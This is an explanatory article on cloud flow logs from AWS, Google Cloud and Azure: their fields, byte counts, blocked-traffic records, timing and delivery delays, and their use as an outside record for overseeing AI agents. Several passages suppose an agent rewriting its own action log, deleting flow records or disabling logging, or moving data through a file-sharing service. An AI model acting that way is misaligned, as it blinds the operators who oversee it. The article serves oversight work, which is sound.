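# Cloud VPC flow logs and what they omit as records of workload traffic

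## What is a cloud flow log, and why consult one about an AI agent?

A cloud flow log lists the network connections of machines that a cloud provider hosts for a customer. Each entry gives the two ends of a connection, how many bytes passed between them and when, but not the data itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud call the feature VPC Flow Logs, and Microsoft's Azure calls it virtual network flow logs. Customers use the logs mainly to find network faults, keep costs down and investigate break-ins.

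The same log can help anyone who wants to check on an AI agent, which here means an AI system that acts through tools and runs its code on a cloud machine. Such an agent runs commands, fetches web pages and installs software. The agent or the software around it usually logs these actions, but the cloud provider writes the flow log from outside the machine.

### Packets, flows and addresses

Data crosses a network in packets, typically of up to about 1,500 bytes. Each packet has a header, which holds what the network needs for delivery, and a payload, which is the content. The header includes the IP addresses of the sending and receiving machines and a number for the protocol, usually TCP (for connections in which everything must arrive, and in order) or UDP (for single messages). TCP and UDP packets also carry two port numbers, which keep a machine's many exchanges separate. By convention,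 servers listen on particular ports for particular kinds of traffic, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic and 22 for remote login.

A packet's five-tuple is its source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol number. A flow is all packets that share a five-tuple at one capture point within a given time span, and a flow record is the log entry that summarises it. The Internet standard, *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), lets any property the packets share define a flow, but treats the five-tuple as the traditional choice. A flow defined by the five-tuple covers only one direction, so a request and its reply are strictly two flows. A long download can fill several records, one for each time span, and can be recorded again at a second capture point along its path.

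Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs*, the documentation of the Azure service, includes a sample log in which a machine with the address 10.0.0.6 opened a TCP connection to port 443 at 104.16.218.84 shortly after nine o'clock (UTC) on 14 September 2022. The machine sent 2,217 bytes in 22 packets and received 32,466 bytes in 33 packets, and the connection ended about five and a half seconds later. The machine fetched this data, probably from a web server, but the log does not record which page it fetched or which program made the request. The program might have been an AI agent, a person's browser or an automatic updater.

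Encryption has little effect on what a flow log records. Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts the payload but leaves visible the addresses and sizes that the log holds. The log is also a poor guide to whether traffic was encrypted. AWS's *Flow log records* describes an optional field for a flow's encryption status, but for connections to certain AWS service endpoints, AWS fills it in from the port number without looking at the packet data. This can be wrong because software doesn't have to follow port conventions.

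Anyone who needs the content of the traffic has to capture whole packets, which is expensive. *Flow Monitoring Explained*, a tutorial by Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, puts the size of flow data at roughly 1/2000 of the original traffic. The ratio comes from measurements of one day of traffic between the University of Twente and the Dutch research network, which shrinks from 2.1 terabytes to about a gigabyte. AWS offers full capture as a separate service, Traffic Mirroring, which its security guidance page *VPC Flow Logs Analysis* recommends to customers who want to analyse complete traffic. A customer can afford to keep flow logs running on every machine all year, which is a large part of their appeal for unplanned investigations.

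A cloud machine is usually a virtual machine, or guest, which is a computer made of software that shares a physical host with other guests. It sends and receives traffic through a virtual network card, called a network interface, which belongs to a private network that the customer sets up inside the provider's data centres. AWS and Google call this private network a VPC (virtual private cloud), and Azure calls it a virtual network. Customers divide it into subnets. Flow logs usually capture traffic at the network interface. A customer who turns on logging for a whole VPC or subnet gets records from each interface in it, as AWS's *Flow logs basics* explains.

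Network address translation (NAT) makes the addresses in a record harder to interpret because it rewrites them so that many machines can share one external address. The address 10.0.0.6 in the Azure sample is private and can't be used on the public Internet, so the logs of a website this machine visits will contain a different, public address. A record from the far side of a NAT gateway likewise contains the gateway's address instead of the machine's, which is the one an investigator would want.

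The other service is DNS, the Internet's directory of names. Programs mostly use names such as example.org, so before connecting, a program sends the name to a DNS resolver, which returns an address. The flow record of the connection contains the address but not the name. Since one address often serves many unrelated websites, an investigator cannot reliably tell from the address which name the agent asked for.

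### From routers to cloud services

Flow logging is older than the cloud. Hofstede and colleagues trace its published origins to a working group in 1991 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets Internet standards. The group closed in 1993, mainly because equipment makers were not interested, and partly because many people then thought a free Internet should have no traffic capture of this kind. The technique returned through the router maker Cisco, whose devices kept a table of current flows to forward packets faster. Cisco later discovered that the table was also useful as a record. It patented the result, NetFlow, in 1996, and the open standard IPFIX followed in 2013.

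Cloud providers then introduced their own flow logs. AWS announced VPC Flow Logs on 10 June 2015 (AWS, 2015). Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Network Watcher* (2017), dated 22 February, announced a preview of Azure's first version, which logged traffic per network security group (a set of firewall rules). Its successor, which logs whole virtual networks, became generally available on 24 April 2024. Google Cloud's *VPC release notes* date the beta of its service to 29 March 2018 and general availability to 28 June 2018. They also list new kinds of record as recently as August and October 2026, so older descriptions of what Google logs may be out of date.

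### Who writes the record

Until June 2015, AWS customers who wanted flow data installed monitoring programs on their own machines. The launch post, AWS's *VPC Flow Logs*, names two drawbacks: the programs cost some performance, and they gave a view of only those flows that were visible to the machine. (The post calls these programs "agents", and AWS elsewhere calls flow logs "agentless". In both places the word means monitoring software and has nothing to do with AI.)

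Flow logs moved traffic recording into the provider's own infrastructure. AWS's current documentation, *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs*, describes collection "outside of the path of your network traffic". Microsoft collects its logs through the Azure platform. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*, the share of packets captured varies with the load on the physical host, so Google captures them on the host, underneath the guest.

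The providers advertise this arrangement for its performance, because a customer can turn logging on without slowing anything down. For someone examining an agent, it matters more that code inside the guest controls only the guest's files and processes, even with full administrator rights. The code can delete a command history, stop a monitoring program or rewrite a log file, but the provider's capture continues.

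This protection covers the capture but not everything that happens afterwards. The finished records are stored in the customer's cloud account, where anyone with the right permissions, possibly including the agent, can delete them or switch the logging off. The agent can also still choose what traffic to send. If it passes data through an ordinary file-sharing service, the record will correctly give the service's address but won't help identify the recipient.

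Unlike a flow log, an agent's own action log typically comes from the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results to the model. The harness records each command and result. For most purposes this log is much more informative than a flow log, because it contains the text of the commands, their order and often the model's stated reasons.

The action log also has two weaknesses, only one of which involves misconduct. The other is incomplete coverage. A harness records the command it passed on, but that command can cause further activity that never passes through the harness. If the agent installs a software package, the action log has one line for the installation. Meanwhile, the installer may contact several servers, and a script inside the package may contact another that neither the agent nor its operator has heard of. All of these connections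 leave through the network interface.

The other weakness is that the log may not be independent of the agent under investigation. If the agent has write access to the log file, it can alter it. If the "log" is really the model's own summary of its work, it is only as reliable as the model.

A flow log is useful mostly because its errors differ from those in the agent's action log. Suppose the action log lists ten minutes of local tests and no network use, but the flow log shows 400 megabytes going to an unfamiliar address in the same period. The mismatch does not prove that the agent sent anything, since a backup program on the same machine would leave the same trace. But it gives the investigator a time, an address and a quantity to ask about, and these stay in the flow log even if the action log is false or incomplete. Agreement between the two logs is also useful, but less so. If a web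 request in the action log coincides with a connection to port 443, that fits the agent's account but also many others.

### "Source of truth", and its limits

The providers do not list checking up on AI agents among the purposes of these logs. AWS suggests using them to diagnose firewall rules that are too strict, monitor the traffic that reaches a machine, and determine the direction of traffic. Google Cloud lists network monitoring, controlling network costs, and forensics, which lets a customer look up which addresses communicated with each other, and when, after an incident. eWeek's *Google Introduces Network Logging, Monitoring Tool for Cloud Customers* (2018), published when the service was new, reported that Google product manager Ines Envid described a more specific use, spotting traffic from unexpected sources and unexpected volumes of data leaving a network. Microsoft's list is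 similar but adds compliance, for which it suggests using flow data to verify that a network is isolated.

Forensics is the closest of these uses to examining an agent, but compliance checks resemble it in one important way: they depend on the log being complete. Most of the other uses tolerate gaps. A planner can still forecast capacity if one small connection in a hundred is missing. An engineer who suspects a firewall rule needs only one blocked connection to confirm it, and an investigator with a known hostile address is looking for entries that contain it. Someone verifying isolation, however, concludes from the absence of entries that nothing happened, so one missing entry can make the conclusion false. Questions about agents are often of this kind. For example, an operator who has given an agent a short list of permitted destinations wants to confirm that it contacted nothing else.

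Microsoft calls flow logs "the source of truth for all network activity in your cloud environment" in its documentation. HarshaCS (2024) promises "a complete trail of user and application activity" in *Network traffic observability with virtual network flow logs*, the Azure Networking Blog post that announced their general availability.

Neither phrase is literally true. The documentation with the "source of truth" line also limits the log to supported workloads (a workload is the program, container or virtual machine whose traffic the provider records). It warns that logging stops if the customer changes the storage account's access keys, and resumes only after someone disables and re-enables it. A reader with the user name Gklee comments under the blog post that some of Azure's own infrastructure traffic, such as name lookups through Azure DNS, never appears in the logs, and that this is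 confusing when troubleshooting.

The other two providers claim less. On the day AWS launched its flow logs, it published a list of traffic they leave out, and it now warns that it may skip some records because of a capacity limit or an internal error. Google Cloud says it does not capture every packet. "Source of truth" is defensible in a weaker sense. Although the flow log is incomplete, it is worth consulting because it is probably the broadest record most customers have of their network traffic, and the machines it covers do not write it.

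The usefulness of a flow log depends heavily on the statement it is meant to support. One record is enough to support "The machine that ran the agent exchanged data with this address shortly after nine." Supporting "The agent uploaded the customer file" requires more evidence, because the traffic has to be tied to the agent rather than to other software on the machine, and the log records how much data was sent but not which file. "The agent contacted nobody outside the permitted list" can be false because of a single connection that the provider never recorded. An operator, an auditor or a regulator might want to make any of these statements after an incident. Which of them, and which others like them, does a flow record or the lack of one support?

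## What do AWS, Google Cloud and Azure write in a record?

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all log addresses, ports, packet and byte counts, and times, but the same number can mean different things depending on the provider. On Google Cloud, a count of zero bytes can mean that a connection opened but carried no data. On Azure, it can mean that a firewall blocked the connection or that the connection has only just begun.

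### An AWS record in the default format

AWS writes each record as one line of text, with spaces between the fields. AWS's *Flow log record examples* includes a line from an SSH connection (SSH is the usual protocol for remote login). It has the fourteen fields that a customer gets without changing any settings, always in this order:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 2 | Version of the record format |
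| account-id | 123456789010 | AWS account that owns the network interface |
| interface-id | eni-1235b8ca123456789 | Network interface at which AWS captured the traffic |
| srcaddr | 172.31.16.139 | Source address |
| dstaddr | 172.31.16.21 | Destination address, here the interface's own |
| srcport | 20641 | Source port, a temporary one |
| dstport | 22 | Destination port, by convention SSH |
| protocol | 6 | TCP (UDP is 17, and ICMP, which ping uses, is 1) |
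| packets | 20 | Packets in this direction |
| bytes | 4249 | Bytes in this direction |
| start | 1418530010 | 04:06:50 UTC on 14 December 2014 |
| end | 1418530070 | One minute later |
| action | ACCEPT | The customer's firewall rules let the traffic through |
| log-status | OK | Logging worked normally |

The line records that 172.31.16.139 sent 4,249 bytes to port 22, the remote-login port, on 172.31.16.21. A second line records the replies, with the addresses and ports swapped. 172.31.16.139 probably opened the connection, because servers listen on port 22, but no default field confirms this. The line also has no machine name, so the reader has to look up which machine the interface belonged to at the time.

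### The optional AWS fields

The current list in AWS's documentation has forty more fields. They appear only if the customer asks for them in a custom format, which can also leave out any of the default fields as long as at least one field remains. AWS groups the fields by the version that introduced them:

| Version | What the fields contain |
|---|---|
| 3 | IDs of the VPC, subnet and machine; TCP flags; traffic type (such as IPv4 or IPv6); the packet's original addresses |
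| 4 | Region and zone |
| 5 | AWS service at either end; direction; route out of the VPC |
| 7 | Names and IDs from ECS, an AWS service that runs containers |
| 8 | Reason for a rejection |
| 9 | ID of a regional NAT gateway |
| 10 | Encryption status |
| 11 | The customer's tags; type of interface; next interface on the path |

The list has no version 6 fields. AWS added the container fields on 14 May 2024, according to its *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) flow logs extends support for Amazon Elastic* (2024). It added the newest group on 10 June 2026, according to *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026), and AWS re:Post's *How do I use VPC Flow Logs tag and next-hop fields* lists that group as version 11.

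The version number at the start of a record is the highest version among the fields the customer chose, so a log created today with the default fields still contains version 2 records. Many of the fields below would help in examining an agent, but the default format has none of them, and an investigator can't add them after an incident to records that AWS has already written.

The TCP flags are probably the most useful addition. SYN marks a request to open a connection, SYN-ACK marks the reply, FIN closes the connection and RST aborts it. AWS gives FIN the value 1, SYN 2, RST 4 and SYN-ACK 18, and combines the values of all packets in the record. If a connection opens and closes within the time span that a record covers, the record for the side that opened it has the value 3 (SYN and FIN) and the record for the side that answered has 19 (SYN-ACK and FIN). Packets that carry only data or acknowledgements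 add nothing to the value, so a record from the middle of a long connection has the value 0.

In one of AWS's examples, an outside machine at 52.213.180.42 opens two connections to port 5001 on a machine in the VPC. The TCP flags value is 2 in the outside machine's records and 18 in the records of the replies, which shows that the outside machine opened the connections. One connection closes in the next time span, where the records for both directions have the value 1. An investigator can't tell from those two records alone which side opened the connection, and needs the record that covers its start.

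Version 3 also has a second pair of address fields, pkt-srcaddr and pkt-dstaddr, which matter when traffic passes through a NAT gateway. For example, a machine at 10.0.1.5 contacts 203.0.113.5 on the Internet through a gateway whose own address is 10.0.0.220. The gateway's record of the first hop has 10.0.0.220 as dstaddr and 203.0.113.5 as pkt-dstaddr. With only the default fields, the gateway's log would have one line from the machine to the gateway and another from the gateway to the Internet address, and the addresses wouldn't show that the two lines belong together. The log of the machine's own interface gives the Internet address as both dstaddr and pkt-dstaddr, so it doesn't have this problem.

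The version 5 fields help identify destinations inside AWS. In an AWS example, a machine sends 471 bytes to Amazon S3, the company's file-storage service, and receives 15,044 bytes. The outgoing record lists "S3" as the destination service and has the path value 8, which stands for an Internet gateway. AWS works out the service name from the IP address range, so the label is the same whether an agent uploads a file to its operator's storage or to a stranger's.

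### A Google Cloud record

Google Cloud writes each record as JSON, a text format in which every value has a name and groups of values can nest. In an example from Google Cloud's *About traffic flows*, a virtual machine at 10.10.0.2 sends 1,224 bytes to 203.0.113.5 on the Internet and receives 5,342 bytes in reply. Arranged as JSON with Google's field names, and with dots where the example has no value, the record of the request looks like this:

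```
{
  "connection": {
    "src_ip": "10.10.0.2",  "dest_ip": "203.0.113.5",
    "src_port": ...,  "dest_port": ...,  "protocol": ...
  },
  "reporter": "SRC",
  "start_time": ...,  "end_time": ...,
  "packets_sent": ...,
  "bytes_sent": 1224,
  "src_instance": { "vm_name": ...,  "zone": ... },
  "src_vpc": { "vpc_name": ...,  "subnetwork_name": ... },
  "dest_location": { "country": ...,  "city": ...,  "asn": ... },
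  "internet_routing_details": { "egress_as_path": ... }
}
```

The connection field holds the five-tuple. The reporter field gives the end of the flow where Google captured the traffic, and "SRC" means the source. The reply has its own record with the addresses swapped, and its reporter is "DEST" because the same virtual machine is now the destination.

Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records* calls every field down to bytes_sent a base field, and every record includes these. The four groups after it are metadata, or annotations, which a customer can drop to save storage costs. They give the virtual machine's name and zone, its network, the estimated location of the outside address, and the networks that the traffic crosses to reach it. The asn value is the registered number of the network that the outside address belongs to. It often identifies a hosting company or an Internet provider,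 which is a useful place to start when investigating an unfamiliar address.

Google's logging service wraps each record in an outer layer with its own timestamp. *Google VPC Flow Logs*, from the documentation of the security company Sekoia, shows a raw entry from June 2022 in which that timestamp matches the time of receipt to the nanosecond. To find out when the traffic flowed, an investigator should use start_time and end_time instead.

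Google records traffic between two of a customer's virtual machines twice if both have logging turned on. A request of 1,224 bytes and a reply of 5,342 bytes then produce four records, two from each machine. Adding up all four gives 13,132 bytes, twice the 6,566 that the machines exchanged. Counting only one machine's records avoids the error. Adding up AWS records can cause the same error, because each interface on the path has its own records.

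Google has also changed the format several times this autumn. According to Google Cloud, on 19 October 2026 it added the translated address and port for traffic through its NAT service, which should make it easier to match a machine's record with the log of a website that the machine visited. On 3 November, it extended flow logs to IPv6 encapsulation traffic, in which one packet travels inside another.

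### Azure's begin, continue and end entries

Azure also writes JSON, but it packs the details of each flow into a string of thirteen values that Microsoft calls a flow tuple. The outer layers give the network interface, by its hardware (MAC) address, and the firewall rule that allowed or denied the traffic. Microsoft explains the counts with a TCP conversation that has three tuples. The second one starts with these nine values:

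| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | 1493695838 | 03:30:38 UTC on 2 May 2017 |
| Source IP | 185.170.185.105 | An outside machine |
| Destination IP | 10.2.0.4 | The customer's machine |
| Source port | 35370 | A temporary port |
| Destination port | 23 | By convention Telnet, an old and unencrypted form of remote login |
| Protocol | 6 | TCP |
| Flow direction | I | Inbound |
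| Flow state | C | Continuing |
| Flow encryption | NX | Unencrypted, in Azure's terms |

"NX" means that Azure's own network encryption did not protect the traffic, but the content may still have been encrypted another way. For example, all the connections to port 443 in Microsoft's sample log have this code, although they were probably ordinary encrypted web traffic.

The last four values are the packets and bytes sent and received. The first tuple of a connection has the state "B" for begin and no counts. Tuples with the state "C" follow while the connection lasts, and one with "E" marks the end. The three tuples in the example add up as follows:

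| State | Packets sent | Bytes sent | Packets received | Bytes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (begin) | none given | none given | none given | none given |
| C (continue) | 1,021 | 588,096 | 8,005 | 4,610,880 |
| E (end) | 52 | 29,952 | 47 | 27,072 |
| Total | 1,073 | 618,048 | 8,052 | 4,637,952 |

The conversation totals 9,125 packets and 5,256,000 bytes across both directions. Each tuple counts only the traffic since the previous tuple, so a reader has to add them up to get these totals. The end tuple contains only about one percent of the bytes, although it might look like a final total.

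The words "sent" and "received" are also easy to misread. Microsoft defines "sent" as from the source to the destination, and the source here is the outside machine, so the 4.6 megabytes that left the customer's machine are in the "received" columns. Someone investigating a suspected leak who added up only the bytes sent would miss nearly all of the data that left.

The figures in Microsoft's example are illustrative. Every packet has exactly 576 bytes, and the begin tuple is timestamped almost nineteen hours later than the tuple after it. The example also dates from May 2017, when Azure had only the older network security group (NSG) flow logs, so Microsoft probably adapted it from them.

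Microsoft stopped letting customers create the older NSG flow logs on 30 June 2025, and it plans to retire the existing ones on 30 September 2027. Until then, some customers will have both kinds. Microsoft recommends turning off the NSG log before turning on the new one, because running both can record the same traffic twice.

### The three formats compared

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
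| Capture point | Network interface | Virtual machine, serverless endpoint or gateway | Network interface |
| Directions in one record | One | One | Both, with separate counts |
| What "bytes" includes | Headers and payload, judging by AWS's examples | Payload only, as an estimate | Headers and payload |
| TCP flags | Optional, from version 3 | No | No |
| Flow state | No | No | Begin, continue, end or deny |
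| Blocked traffic | REJECT, with counts | Separate drop records since August 2026, with estimated counts | Deny, with counts of zero |
| Firewall rule | No | No | Yes |
| Who opened the connection | Often clear from the flags | Not in ordinary records; optional connection logging since October 2026 | Usually clear from the source and direction |

(A serverless endpoint is a program that Google runs for a customer without giving the customer a machine to manage.)

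### Who opened the connection

For an agent, it matters a great deal which side initiated contact. Machines on the Internet constantly receive unsolicited traffic. The sample log in Microsoft's documentation has nine blocked inbound attempts from six addresses within 26 seconds. Three of the addresses appear twice, each time with a different port. An unfamiliar address in a record is therefore weak evidence that the agent contacted it, unless the investigator can rule out inbound contact from that address.

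AWS's TCP flags usually show which end opened a connection, if the customer asked for them to be recorded. Azure puts both directions into one tuple, so one end has to be listed as the source. In Microsoft's examples this appears to be the end that opened the connection, since the sources have temporary ports and most of the destinations have familiar server ports. If so, the direction letter separates connections the machine opened from those it received.

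Google Cloud states that its flow logs identify the direction of packets but not which end initiated the flow. A reader of ordinary Google records has to guess the initiator from the port numbers, and the guess fails when both ports are unfamiliar. Since 7 October 2026, a customer can also turn on TCP connection logging, which Google Cloud says captures outbound connection attempts and acknowledged inbound connections. An operator can use the outbound records to see what an agent tried to reach, whether or not the connection succeeded. The option works only for TCP and doesn't cover traffic from before the customer turned it on.

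### Header fields and annotations

The capture system copies the five-tuple from the packet headers. Packets don't contain machine names, tags or countries, so the provider adds these by matching an address or interface against its own inventory.

AWS calls fields that do not come directly from the packet header "best effort approximations" that may be missing or inaccurate. Google Cloud gives much the same warning about its metadata, but says its base fields come directly from packet headers. That description is slightly simplified, because the base fields include a flow's total bytes and round-trip time, which no packet header contains. Google has to count or measure these, but they still come from observing the traffic.

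Google's documentation describes cases where annotations are missing or incomplete. The name of a Google service may be missing if a request takes longer than 60 seconds. If a machine uses the same five-tuple to reach several Google services, the record names only one of them, which Google picks at random. Unless the customer has set up logging for the whole organisation, a record may also lack the name of the machine at the other end because that machine belongs to a different project, so a missing name does not necessarily mean that the traffic involved an outside party.

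Annotations can also affect whether a record reaches the log, because Google lets customers keep only the records that match a filter, and the filter can test annotations as well as base fields. If an operator keeps only records that carry the name of the agent's virtual machine, the filter should discard any record to which Google fails to add that name. A filter on the machine's address would be safer, provided the address stays the same.

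Header fields are more reliable, but they can mislead in two ways. At an AWS NAT gateway, as in the example above, dstaddr can be the gateway's address even though the packet was going elsewhere. The sender writes the header, so software with full control of a machine can also put in a false source address. Google Cloud drops such packets unless the customer has allowed the machine to forward traffic for others, and the reason appears in the drop record as SPOOFED_SOURCE.

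### What a byte count includes

Microsoft's byte counts include both the packet header and the payload. Google Cloud estimates the payload alone, so a packet without any payload counts as zero bytes. For Falcon, a protocol for fast traffic between machines, Google counts headers at the sending end but not at the receiving end, so the two byte counts for one flow can differ. AWS defines its field only as the number of bytes transferred, without specifying whether that includes headers.

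AWS's own examples strongly suggest that its byte counts include packet headers. In one, a machine receiving a large upload sends back 1,219 packets totaling 63,388 bytes, or exactly 52 bytes per packet. A TCP acknowledgement with no payload is typically the same size, with a 20-byte IP header and a 32-byte TCP header, and would add nothing to the total if AWS counted only payload.

The upload in the other direction also suggests that AWS counts headers. Its packets average about 1,477 bytes, but a standard 1,500-byte packet with 52 bytes of headers has room for only 1,448 bytes of payload. In AWS's ping example, four packets total 336 bytes, or 84 each, which is the usual size of a ping packet with its IP header. This is an inference from samples, since AWS does not state the rule, but counting only payload would not produce these numbers.

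A million bytes of payload need about 691 full packets, whose headers add about 36,000 bytes, so AWS would record roughly 3.6 percent more than Google. The difference is proportionally much larger for short messages, because a packet with ten bytes of data counts as 62 bytes on AWS and ten on Google. A check that raises an alarm above a fixed number of bytes will therefore behave differently on the two clouds if an agent sends many small messages.

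These counts would exactly match the size of a file only by coincidence. Encryption and web protocols add bytes, TCP resends lost packets, and compression can make a file much smaller before it is sent. If a record shows 400 megabytes and the file in question is 390 megabytes, the similarity suggests that the traffic included that file.

### How blocked attempts appear

An operator may care about blocked connections as much as successful ones. If a firewall blocks a connection to a forbidden address, no data has leaked, but the agent or some other program on the machine still tried to reach it.

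AWS marks traffic that did not get through as REJECT and records its packet and byte counts. The causes AWS lists include the customer's firewall rules and packets arriving after the connection had closed. A REJECT record for traffic to a permitted website can therefore be harmless, showing only late packets from an ordinary visit. A new connection attempt starts with a SYN, which late packets normally don't contain, so a REJECT record with a TCP flag value of 2 (SYN) is good evidence of an attempt to open a connection. The reject-reason field is less helpful because it has only two possible values, BPA and EC, and stays empty for every other reason.

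Packet size can also hint at whether rejected traffic belongs to a new connection or an existing one. AWS's *Determining your VPC's security requirements* has a sample record of rejected outbound traffic to port 443, with 25 packets and 5,445 bytes, or about 218 bytes per packet. A SYN packet usually has no more than about 60 bytes, so in a real log this record would look more like late packets from an existing connection than repeated attempts to open a new one. The sample is probably invented, however, since its date column and timestamps are about two weeks apart.

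A single exchange can also produce both an ACCEPT and a REJECT record. AWS has two kinds of firewall: security groups, which automatically allow replies to permitted traffic, and network access control lists, which check each direction separately. In AWS's ping example, the request reaches the machine and gets an ACCEPT record, but the access control list blocks the reply, which gets a REJECT record. Similarly, if an agent's outgoing message has an ACCEPT record and the reply has a REJECT record, the message still left. UDP and ping messages can carry data under these conditions, but a TCP connection can't, because it needs a reply before it can open.

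Azure marks a blocked flow "D" for deny. The record also includes the name of the rule that blocked the flow, which AWS and Google records don't. In Microsoft's sample, a rule called BlockHighRiskTCPPortsFromInternet stopped an attempt to reach the SSH port. All four counts in that record are zero, so the reader can't tell how much the sender tried to send. If Azure drops traffic for lacking the required encryption, the rule's name is "unspecified".

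Google recently changed how it records blocked traffic, and its documentation can seem to contradict itself. According to Google Cloud's overview, VPC Flow Logs samples outbound packets before they reach the firewall and inbound packets after they pass it. A blocked outbound packet can therefore appear in the log as if the machine had sent it successfully, while a blocked inbound packet does not appear. But the record format description lists FIREWALL_DENY as a reason for dropped traffic in both directions.

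The two are consistent because the overview describes the standard records, and Google Cloud now also writes a separate type of record for dropped traffic. These drop records became generally available on 27 August 2026. If the firewall blocks an outbound packet, Google Cloud writes both a standard record and a drop record for the sending machine. If it blocks an inbound packet, Google Cloud writes only a drop record for the receiving machine. It still writes a standard record for the sending machine if that machine is also in the customer's cloud and has logging turned on.

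The standard record of a blocked outbound flow looks like a successful transfer, so the reader has to check for a matching drop record. The drop record's throughput_inclusion field shows whether the standard record's counts include the dropped traffic.

Google records from before 27 August 2026 need more caution, because they can include outbound traffic that the firewall blocked. A blocked attempt to open a TCP connection is fairly easy to recognise, because SYN packets normally have no payload and the record should show zero bytes. UDP has no opening exchange, so a program can send data at once, and the old log could show a large outbound byte count even if the firewall blocked all of it. A customer who also used Google's separate firewall log could check there. Google Cloud's *VPC firewall rules logging overview* explains that this log covers only TCP and UDP, and that a continuous stream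 produces a single entry, however long it lasts. Without that log, the best evidence that outbound traffic got past the firewall is a record of a reply from the address and port it was sent to.

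## What time span does a record cover, and when does it arrive?

A flow record adds up the packets of one flow over a limited time span, called the aggregation interval, and doesn't show how the traffic was distributed within it. An agent that sends 200 kilobytes in one second can produce the same byte count as one that spreads them over a minute. The provider also needs time to write and deliver the record, so an investigator who looks one minute after a connection will often find no record of it yet.

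### Aggregation intervals

On AWS, the interval lasts up to ten minutes by default, and the customer can shorten the maximum to one minute. For network interfaces attached to Nitro machines (Nitro is the hardware platform behind most current AWS machine types), the interval is always one minute or less, whatever the customer chose. AWS does not specify this exception for interfaces that belong to no machine, such as a NAT gateway's, so a machine's record and the gateway's record of the same traffic may cover different time spans.

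Google Cloud offers six aggregation intervals: 5 seconds (the default), 30 seconds, and 1, 5, 10 or 15 minutes. Longer intervals reduce the number of records for long-lasting connections, as Google Cloud points out, and so save money.

Azure collects flow logs every minute, but the time span a flow tuple covers varies. Azure writes a continue tuple every five minutes between a connection's begin and end tuples, so the counts in one tuple can cover anything from a few milliseconds to five minutes.

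The differences are large for long connections. If a machine uploads data steadily for an hour over one connection, Google would write about 720 outgoing records at its default setting (before any sampling) and about four at its longest. AWS would write about 60 outgoing records with one-minute intervals or six with ten-minute intervals. Azure would write a begin tuple, an end tuple and about eleven in between.

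### How accurate are the timestamps?

Each AWS record gives a start and an end time, in whole seconds, for the flow's first and last packets within the interval. For a long connection, the start time is therefore usually not when the connection opened. According to AWS, the start time may be up to 60 seconds too early or too late, and the end time up to 60 seconds too late.

An earlier version of the same AWS page said only that the start time could be late. The change matters when ruling out a cause. Suppose a record starts at 14:00:10 and ends at 14:00:51, and the agent ran a command at 14:00:40. Under the old definition, the first packet came no later than 14:00:10, so the command couldn't have sent it. The new definition allows the first packet to come after the recorded start time, so the command could have sent it.

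Google's start_time and end_time are the times of the first and last packets that Google Cloud observed in the interval. Because Google samples packets, the real traffic may have started earlier and finished later. A Google record can therefore make a flow look shorter than it was, whereas an AWS record can make it look longer.

Azure records the time of each change in a flow's state to the millisecond, but Microsoft gives no margin of error. Its sample log suggests that these timestamps may be less exact than they look. One connection to port 443 has the same start and end timestamp, although the two sides exchanged seven packets. TCP needs one round trip to open a connection and another to fetch data, so this is plausible only if the server was very close.

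Each Azure record also has an outer time field for when Azure logged the events. In that sample, the outer time is 09:00:52, but the events inside happened between 08:59:49 and 09:00:22. A second sample, in Microsoft's *Read flow logs*, has events 22 to 67 seconds older than the record. Sorting by the outer time can misplace an event by about a minute, so an investigator should use the times in the tuples.

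Azure precisely timestamps the start and end of a connection, but not the data transfers within it. If an agent opens a connection at 14:00, uploads a file at 14:03 and leaves the connection open, the upload appears in the 14:05 tuple, which shows only that the data moved at some point in those five minutes.

### How long does delivery take?

After the aggregation interval ends, AWS typically takes about 5 minutes to deliver records to CloudWatch Logs, its log search service, and about 10 minutes to deliver them to S3. Delivery is best-effort, and AWS warns that it can take longer.

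Google publishes no typical delivery time for Cloud Logging, where its flow records go first. Google Cloud says that flow logs introduce "no delay", but it means delay to the customer's traffic. The nearest thing to an official figure is in a Google Skills training exercise, which tells learners to wait a few minutes if the flow log has not appeared.

Customers who want to keep Google's records for longer often copy them to Cloud Storage, its file-storage service, but the copies take much longer to arrive. Google Cloud's *View logs routed to Cloud Storage* explains that they arrive in hourly batches and that the first entries may take two to three hours to appear. Late entries go into separate files, and entries within a file may be out of order. Overlapping export rules can also write the same entry more than once, so an investigator should remove duplicates before adding up bytes.

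File names can also give the wrong hour for traffic. Google sorts entries into hourly files by the outer timestamp, which was the time of receipt in the raw Google record described earlier. If that is true of flow logs generally, traffic from 08:59:58 can end up in the nine o'clock file.

The only published figure for Azure's storage files is that Microsoft creates one per hour and updates it "every few minutes". Microsoft gives a delay of 3 to 10 minutes for most Azure resource logs to reach Azure Monitor, its log search service, and says that Azure Virtual Network provides its logs every five minutes. These timings are only a rough guide because flow logs go to storage instead.

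Many Azure customers read their flow logs through traffic analytics, an add-on that summarises the raw files. According to Microsoft's *Traffic analytics schema*, the add-on collects the files every 60 minutes by default, or every 10 minutes if the customer chooses. Processing the data and loading it into the search service can then take up to another hour.

Traffic at the start of an interval appears in the logs after the full interval plus the delivery time. The delay is shorter for traffic at the end of the interval.

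| Where the record is read | Interval | Delivery | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, CloudWatch Logs | 1 minute | About 5 minutes | Up to about 6 minutes |
| AWS, CloudWatch Logs | 10 minutes | About 5 minutes | Up to about 15 minutes |
| AWS, S3 | 1 minute | About 10 minutes | Up to about 11 minutes |
| AWS, S3 | 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | Up to about 20 minutes |
| Google, Cloud Logging | 5 seconds | Not published | Probably a few minutes |
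| Google, Cloud Storage | 5 seconds | Hourly batches | Up to 2 or 3 hours at first |
| Azure storage, start or end of a connection | 1 minute | "Every few minutes" | Several minutes |
| Azure storage, data in a continuing connection | 5 minutes | "Every few minutes" | Perhaps 10 minutes |
| Azure traffic analytics, default | 60 minutes | Up to 1 hour | Up to about 2 hours |
| Azure traffic analytics, faster setting | 10 minutes | Up to 1 hour | Up to about 70 minutes |

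A separate security tool adds its own delay. Google Cloud's *Understand data availability for search*, written for customers of its security product, splits the total wait into the time before the source releases a log, which the product can't shorten, and the time the product takes to ingest it.

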